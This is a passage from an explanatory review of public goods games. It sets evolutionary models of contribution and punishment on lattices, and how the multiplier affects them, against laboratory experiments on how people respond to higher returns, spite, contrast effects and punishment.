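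They call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to two disadvantages of contributing under this rule. Contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff, and it reduces the partners' risk of death, which leaves fewer empty sites for the contributor's offspring. A larger r reduces the payoff loss but increases the help to rivals, and they conclude that the second effect holds contributions down.

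### Why punishment pays

Punishment has the opposite effect on rivals. It is spiteful because it lowers both players' scores, but it also makes the partner's site more likely to become empty. According to the 2010 report, the updating rule itself slightly rewards this.

Under random matching, a punisher is one of somebody else's opponents on an average of eight turns for every turn on which its own survival is at stake. On its own turn, it punishes three partners in each of four groups, which lowers its score by 12 times its severity. On each of the other eight turns, it shares an average of 1.5 groups with the player at risk and lowers that player's score by 1.5β times its severity. If that player dies, the punisher has a one in eight chance of filling the site. Over the eight turns, the expected benefit is therefore proportional to 1.5β, compared with a loss proportional to 12, so punishing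 has a net benefit when β is above 8, even if nobody changes behaviour in response. Shimao and Nakamaru's mathematical analysis also finds that β must exceed the number of opponents.

On the lattice, less efficient punishment can be enough because strict punishers mostly harm players unlike themselves. Along a straight border between a block of strict punishers who contribute and a block of players who neither contribute nor punish, each player has three neighbours on the other side. A death is therefore equally likely to give a site to the opposing block whichever side it occurs on. Each unit of punishment severity takes 1 unit from the punisher and β units from the victim, so punishment helps the punishers' block whenever β exceeds 1. If the border is ragged, β must be higher.

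In *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*, Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) argue that punishers in some earlier simulations may have spread by weakening nearby competitors. Such punishment is selfish in evolutionary terms, because the punisher leaves more offspring. In their model, where offspring can inherit helping and punishing separately, punishment is likely to spread among defectors only if it directly benefits the punisher.

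### How much does a larger multiplier help rivals?

The same accounting shows that help to rivals cannot be the whole explanation for the decline. Suppose that, under random matching, a player contributes 1 unit to each of its groups. On its own turn, this costs 4 and returns r. On the eight turns when somebody else is at risk, the contribution adds an average of 0.375r to that player's score. The contributor's net advantage is therefore

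r − 4 − 0.375r = 0.625r − 4

Because a contribution also helps the contributor's rivals, the break-even multiplier rises from 4 to 6.4, which is consistent with contributions not rising at r = 4. The advantage of contributing still grows with r, because each increase of 1 in r adds 1 to the contributor's own score and only 0.375 to the average score of the players it could replace.

If players competed only with members of their own group, a larger r would do no harm, because a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group at every r.

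On the lattice, the beneficiaries are also likely to be relatives of the contributor. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, studied how these two effects of staying close to home balance out. In the simplest version of his model, females breed on patches of N, and each of their daughters stays on the patch with probability s. An altruist pays a cost c and produces a total benefit b, which the whole patch shares, including the altruist. Her act spreads if

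−c + bR − s²(b − c)R > 0

where R is her average relatedness to the young born on the patch, her own included. The second term is the benefit to relatives, and the third is the loss when the extra young crowd out others on the same patch. Relatedness follows from the same assumptions:

R = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N] s²R

Substituting this into the condition gives b/N > c for any value of s. In public goods terms, c is the unit contributed, b is r and N is the group size G, so contributing spreads only if r exceeds G. The table shows how the terms change for r = 3 and groups of four.

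| Chance of staying | Relatedness R | Benefit to relatives | Loss from crowding | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.03 | −0.12 |

Staying close to home slows selection against contributing but does not reverse it.

Taylor (2010), in *Birth–death symmetry in the evolution of a social trait*, extended the analysis to populations in which players die one at a time. If scores affect survival and a neighbour's offspring replaces each player who dies, as in Shimao and Nakamaru's model, helping a neighbour survive gives the helper no evolutionary advantage in a very large population. In a population of N players, it gives the helper a slight disadvantage, equal to 1/(N − 1) of the advantage the helper would get from an equal gain. With 2,500 players in groups of four, contributing then pays when r exceeds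 4.005. This agrees well with the lattice simulations without punishment, where contributions rose only at r = 4.

The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a larger r to reduce contributions while punishment stays the same. A larger r reduces what a player loses by contributing, and the help to neighbours hardly matters. Taylor's formulas assume that scores affect survival only slightly, which is true of contributions in this model but not of punishment. With the settings of the 2010 report, seven punishments at full severity make death certain for a player whose score would otherwise be zero.

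The decline therefore more likely comes from r's effect on the evolution of punishment, which was also less severe at high r. Nakamaru and Dieckmann (2011), in *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment*, found a related pattern on a lattice with empty sites, where contributions raised neighbours' birth rates, while punishment and the cost of contributing raised death rates. Strict and severe punishment evolved when the cost of contributing was moderate. When the cost was low, players contributed somewhat without punishment, so punishers had little to gain. This explanation does not apply directly to Shimao and Nakamaru's model, because their players contributed almost nothing without punishment when r was below 4.

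Two further simulations could distinguish between the possibilities. One would fix the punishment traits and vary r. Under the theory, contributions should then rise. The other would raise only what partners receive from a contribution and keep the contributor's own return constant. If helping rivals is the cause, contributions should still fall.

### Other updating rules

The effect of a neighbour's success depends on whether scores affect survival or reproduction. Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, explain this by who loses when a player does well. If a player survives, its neighbours lose the chance to fill its site. If it has more offspring, they compete with other players' offspring for empty sites, and the players who lose are on average two steps away. This competition is less local, so the helper's relatives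 bear less of the loss.

The following thresholds come from applying Taylor's 2010 formulas to Shimao and Nakamaru's groups, without punishment and for a large population. The advantage is calculated for a player that contributes 1 unit to each of its four groups.

| What scores affect | How sites change hands | Contributor's net advantage | Contributing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | A neighbour fills the site of a dead player | r − 4 | r = 4 |
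| Number of offspring | Neighbours compete for the site of a player that died at random | 1.375r − 4 | r = 2.9 |
| Number of offspring | An offspring replaces a random neighbour | r − 4 | r = 4 |

Under all three rules the advantage grows with r. The updating rule changes how fast it grows, but not its direction.

When players receive nothing back from their own gifts, a larger benefit can make giving less favourable. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied two-player games on networks where every player has the same total weight of links. Under birth-death updating, more successful players are more likely to be chosen to reproduce, and their offspring replace neighbours, so helping a neighbour increases the chance of being replaced by it. In a population of N players, cooperation with cost C and benefit B spreads only if −(N − 1)C − B is positive.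 This sum is always negative, and a larger B makes it slightly more so. In the public goods game, the contributor's own return far outweighs this effect.

*Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) varies how much a player's own payoff counts when neighbours compete for its site. When payoffs had only a slight influence on the outcome, giving the player's own payoff more weight always made cooperation harder. Beyond a certain weight, cooperation became impossible, and its threshold jumped from plus infinity to minus infinity. A negative threshold implies that larger benefits work against cooperators. Shimao and Nakamaru's rule goes further in one respect, because it counts only the score of the player at risk.

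The rivalry can also be stronger if many players die and are replaced in the same step. A neighbour's survival would then count against the helper, and more so for closer neighbours. Shimao and Nakamaru's players face death one at a time, and in that case a neighbour's survival has almost no weight in Grafen and Archetti's analysis.

The rule also determines whether punishment can spread among strangers. In *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, Nakamaru compared scores that affect only survival with scores that affect only reproduction. In a completely mixed population, defectors who punish other defectors helped cooperators evolve under the survival rule but not under the reproduction rule. On a lattice, under both rules, they helped cooperators who punish.

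Cooperation should do better if players help one set of neighbours and compete with another, as in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations of large groups. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) attributes the advantage of some updating rules to this separation. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues found in *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects* (2021) that cooperation in a spatial public goods game with punishment was most robust when players played and punished locally but adapted globally. Shimao and Nakamaru's random matching does not separate partners from rivals, because the player that fills an empty site has just played with the one that died.

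## What people do in experiments when the multiplier rises

The updating rules in these models are assumptions about behaviour. Economists have studied how real people play the public goods game for more than forty years. In a typical experiment, each participant receives tokens every round and divides them between a private account and the group's pool. Experimenters usually report r/G, the participant's own return on each token contributed, instead of r. If the group size is fixed, the two rise together.

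### Contributions usually rise with the own return

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 at own returns of 0.30 and 0.75, and found less free riding at the higher return. Later studies have mostly found the same. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups and found a statistically significant increase in contributions when the own return was higher.

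The effect is fairly large. Struwe, Blanco and Walker report in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments* (2023) that the higher return raised first-round contributions in Isaac and Walker's groups of four by about 15 per cent of the endowment. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), they put the typical first-round effect of comparable increases at 17 to 30 percentage points.

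Most studies compare only two or three returns, which is too few to reveal a peak. Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, tested twelve, using 648 American participants recruited online. Participants played ten rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round and a constant multiplier between 1.1 and 2.5 (own returns of 0.37 to 0.83). Average contributions rose steeply up to an own return of about 0.55, then more slowly, and levelled off above 0.7 at about 63 per cent of the endowment, with no peak. The gap between the lowest and highest multipliers widened over the ten rounds, as contributions fell from 38 to 17 per cent at the lowest and from 68 to 61 per cent at the highest.

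One limit to the standard finding is group size. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, repeated the comparison between returns of 0.30 and 0.75 with groups of up to 100 students, who mostly earned course credit instead of cash. Contributions again rose with the return in groups of 4 and 10, but not in groups of 40 and 100, because large groups contributed more than small ones at 0.30 and about the same at 0.75.

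In a group of 100, an own return of 0.30 means a multiplier of 30, so full cooperation was worth $14.50 per person per round, compared with 10 cents in a group of four with the same own return. Goeree et al. (2002) point out that raising the own return always makes contributing both cheaper for the contributor and more valuable to everybody else. Results from the large groups suggest that people respond to the value to others as well as to their own cost.

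A higher multiplier may not raise contributions when people decide only once. In Struwe and colleagues' main 2024 experiment, 716 people in Britain and Austria made a single decision in groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.6 or 3.2. With the higher multiplier, contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower when the endowment stayed the same, and 4.7 points higher when the endowment was halved to keep the maximum earnings equal. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the experiment was only large enough to detect a difference of about 8 points. What people expected others to give did not change significantly either.

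This conflicts with the first round of van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, where contributions rose with the multiplier. Their participants had played two practice rounds and knew more rounds would follow. Struwe and colleagues think the prospect of further rounds can affect even the first decision. The evolutionary models describe players who adjust over many rounds, so the repeated experiments are the better comparison.

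Outside the laboratory, *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* reports a similar pattern among 30 reindeer herders, who could give petrol to their herding group. The multiplier was always 1.5, but the groups had between 14 and 76 members, so herders in smaller groups got a higher return on their own contributions. Herders with a higher return gave more.

### Giving less than everything when giving pays

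In the aspiration model of Lu, Zhu and Dai, a larger r reduces cooperation mostly when r is above the group size, where contributing raises a player's own payoff. Van den Berg and colleagues used only multipliers below the group size, but a few other experiments include multipliers above it.

Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, found that people gave much less than everything when giving everything was their best choice. The shortfall was at least as large as the amount people gave when giving nothing was best. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai and compared them with the original Japanese players. Groups of seven played ten rounds at an own return of 0.7 (r = 4.9) and ten at 1/0.7, or about 1.43 (r = 10). Half the groups began with the low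 return and the other half with the high one.

Saijo and Nakamura attribute the shortfall to spite. Whatever the multiplier, withholding a unit raises a player's payoff by 1 unit relative to each other member's, so someone who mainly wants to earn more than the others has a reason to withhold even when contributing would raise their own payoff.

Spite seems to vary between groups of players. At r = 10, the Japanese players' average contribution was significantly below 7.7 of their 10 units when they had played the low-return game first, and below 6.1 when they had not. The corresponding limits for the Chinese players were 9.3 and 7.7. Saijo and colleagues also cite a Canadian replication that found no spite. Spite can also promote cooperation. In Cason, Saijo and colleagues' *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, free riding declined over time, and they attribute the decline to spite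 rather than kindness.

Confusion may explain some of the shortfall. *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wardil, Silva and da Silva, 2019) reports a later experiment in which almost no participant recognised that the choice that maximised their own earnings did not depend on what the others did. Spite and confusion keep contributions below the maximum, but both Chinese and Japanese players in the earlier experiment still contributed significantly more at r = 10 than at r = 4.9.

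### Alternating between r = 2 and r = 6

The claim that high multipliers reduce human cooperation most likely comes from Wardil and colleagues. They recruited 85 students at a Brazilian university, who played 30 rounds in groups of four that were reshuffled every round. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. For 36 of the students, r was 2 in every round, so each token a student contributed returned 0.5 tokens to that student. For the other 49, r was 2 in odd rounds and 6 in even rounds. When r was 6, each contributed token returned 1.5 tokens to the contributor, so students earned the most by contributing everything.

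Students who alternated between r = 2 and r = 6 contributed less on average in the r = 2 rounds than students who always played at r = 2, and more of them contributed nothing. Wardil and colleagues had expected the good experience of the r = 6 rounds to carry over and make people more generous at r = 2. The alternating students contributed more in the r = 6 rounds than in the r = 2 rounds, although many still did not give everything.

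Wardil and colleagues sorted contributions into five levels, from nothing to all 20 tokens, and estimated how likely players were to move from each level to any other between rounds. They then compared a model in which these probabilities were the same in every treatment with one in which they could differ. A likelihood-ratio test favoured the second model (p < 0.000001). The table shows their estimates for round 10 at r = 2.

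| Chance of staying at the same level | r = 2 throughout | Alternating r = 2 and r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who contribute nothing | 60% | 70% |
| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | 54% | 76% |
| Average over the five levels | 49% | 66% |

The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test is based on individual players, but players in the same session met repeatedly and could influence one another, and there were only seven sessions. Two details of the design could also have lowered contributions in the alternating treatment. Robots that never contributed filled incomplete groups in every alternating session, but in only two of the three constant sessions. Wardil and colleagues also set the exchange rate so that the maximum payoff was the same in both treatments. Full cooperation produces twice as many tokens in the alternating treatment, so each token there was worth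 about half as much money, and less was at stake in the r = 2 rounds.

Wardil and colleagues suggest that the r = 6 rounds set a reference point against which people judged gains and losses. A contributed token returned 1.5 tokens in one round and only 0.5 in the next, which made the second look like a bad investment. Participants' written descriptions of their strategies afterwards fit this explanation. But Wardil and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the results, so they did not design the experiment to test it.

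The experiment shows an effect of contrast between rounds, but it does not show that a constant high multiplier harms cooperation, because nobody played at r = 6 throughout. Wardil and colleagues acknowledge the missing treatment and attribute it to limited funds and logistics.

Saijo and colleagues' experiment suggests that the contrast may matter only when high and low rounds alternate quickly. Their players played ten rounds at one return, then ten at the other. Playing at the high return first did not significantly change contributions at the low return in either country. People gave more at the high return if they had played at the low one first, which may be a contrast effect in the other direction, although practice could also explain it. In an earlier experiment, *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) gave players new random returns after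 every decision. Wardil and colleagues considered work of this type too complex to show how one kind of game affects another.

### Punishment in the laboratory

Simulations suggest that a larger multiplier and a larger fine can partly substitute for each other. The broadest test with people is Alsobay, Rand and colleagues' *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025). They varied 14 features of the game at once, including how much a player got back from each coin they contributed (from 0.06 to 0.7 coins), the price of punishing, and how much a punished player lost per coin spent. The 7,100 participants played under 360 conditions, half of which allowed punishment.

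Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first wave of experiments, and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. But fines and punishment costs used up more than the extra cooperation produced. Alsobay and colleagues scored earnings from 0, if nobody contributes, to 1, if everybody does, with no punishment in either case. On this scale, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The effect ranged from a 44 per cent loss in some conditions to a 43 per cent gain in others.

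To find out why, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict earnings in the second. A higher return on players' own contributions consistently made punishment more beneficial, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions much. The amount a punished player lost relative to the punisher's cost was the least important feature. Whether players could talk to each other was by far the most important, and scrambling that information raised the prediction error by 60 per cent.

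These results offer little support for a precise trade-off between r and the fine, at least for earnings. But they cannot rule out a best intermediate value of either, because the model included only linear effects and interactions between pairs of features. It therefore could not represent earnings that rise and then fall as the own return increases. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that the weak result for the strength of punishment may partly reflect overfitting to chance patterns in the first wave.

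How the pool converts contributions into payoffs can matter more than either parameter. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared the linear game with a "weakest-link" game, in which the smallest contribution in the group determines what everyone receives. A player who gives less than the others in the weakest-link game therefore cannot benefit from their higher contributions. Groups of four students in Valencia played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. In the linear game, each unit contributed returned 0.5 units to the contributor. Each punishment point took 2 units from the punisher and 6 from the punished player.

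| | Linear game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good produced, without punishment | 41% of maximum | 53% of maximum |
| Public good produced, with punishment | 60% of maximum | 83% of maximum |
| Groups that earned more with punishment | 4 of 15 | 11 of 14 |

The main difference was in antisocial punishment, in which players fine people who contributed more than they did. It occurred in 33 per cent of possible cases in the linear game and 8 per cent in the weakest-link game. Because every group played without punishment first, some of the improvement could come from starting afresh, but that doesn't explain why the improvement was so much larger in the weakest-link game. Fatas and Mateu kept both the own return and the fine constant, so their experiment doesn't test how r and punishment interact.

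### Do people imitate, or settle for enough?

Imitation models predict that contributions in random groups decline whenever r is below the group size. Contributions usually do decline in repeated experiments, but not to zero. In Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100, between 35 and 40 per cent of players gave nothing in the tenth round, while 15 to 20 per cent still gave everything.

Isaac and colleagues compared their data with a model based on the replicator equation. The model predicts that contributions keep falling towards zero and that groups with the same multiplier follow the same path. For example, it predicts the same path for groups of four with an own return of 0.75 and groups of ten with an own return of 0.30, because r = 3 in both cases. The model captured some features of the data, but neither prediction held entirely.

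Many of these players could not have copied the highest earners, because Isaac and colleagues, like Wardil and colleagues, showed participants only their own results and the group's total contribution. Contributions at r = 2 still declined in Wardil and colleagues' experiment, so something other than payoff imitation must have caused the decline, such as learning from one's own earnings or reacting to how little others give.

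The second possibility has much support. Chaudhuri's survey *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* describes many participants as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Fatas and Mateu observed similar behavior in their linear game, where people who had given less than the rest of their group raised their contributions and people who had given more lowered theirs. Before fines, the lowest contributor in a group always earns the most, so players who copied the best earner would never raise their contributions. However, the rounds in Fatas and Mateu's game included punishment, so low contributors may have given more to avoid fines.

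The evidence on aspirations is indirect and mixed. Players in Wardil and colleagues' alternating treatment earned more tokens and changed their contributions less often, as they would if high earnings made them content. But if the r = 6 rounds raised the standard by which they judged the r = 2 rounds, their aspirations changed with experience, whereas the decline in cooperation in Lu, Zhu and Dai's model depends on fixed aspirations.

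These experiments show how people respond to the return on their own contributions. They do not test whether cooperators in clusters protect each other as they do on a lattice, because none of the experiments gave people fixed neighbours in overlapping groups.
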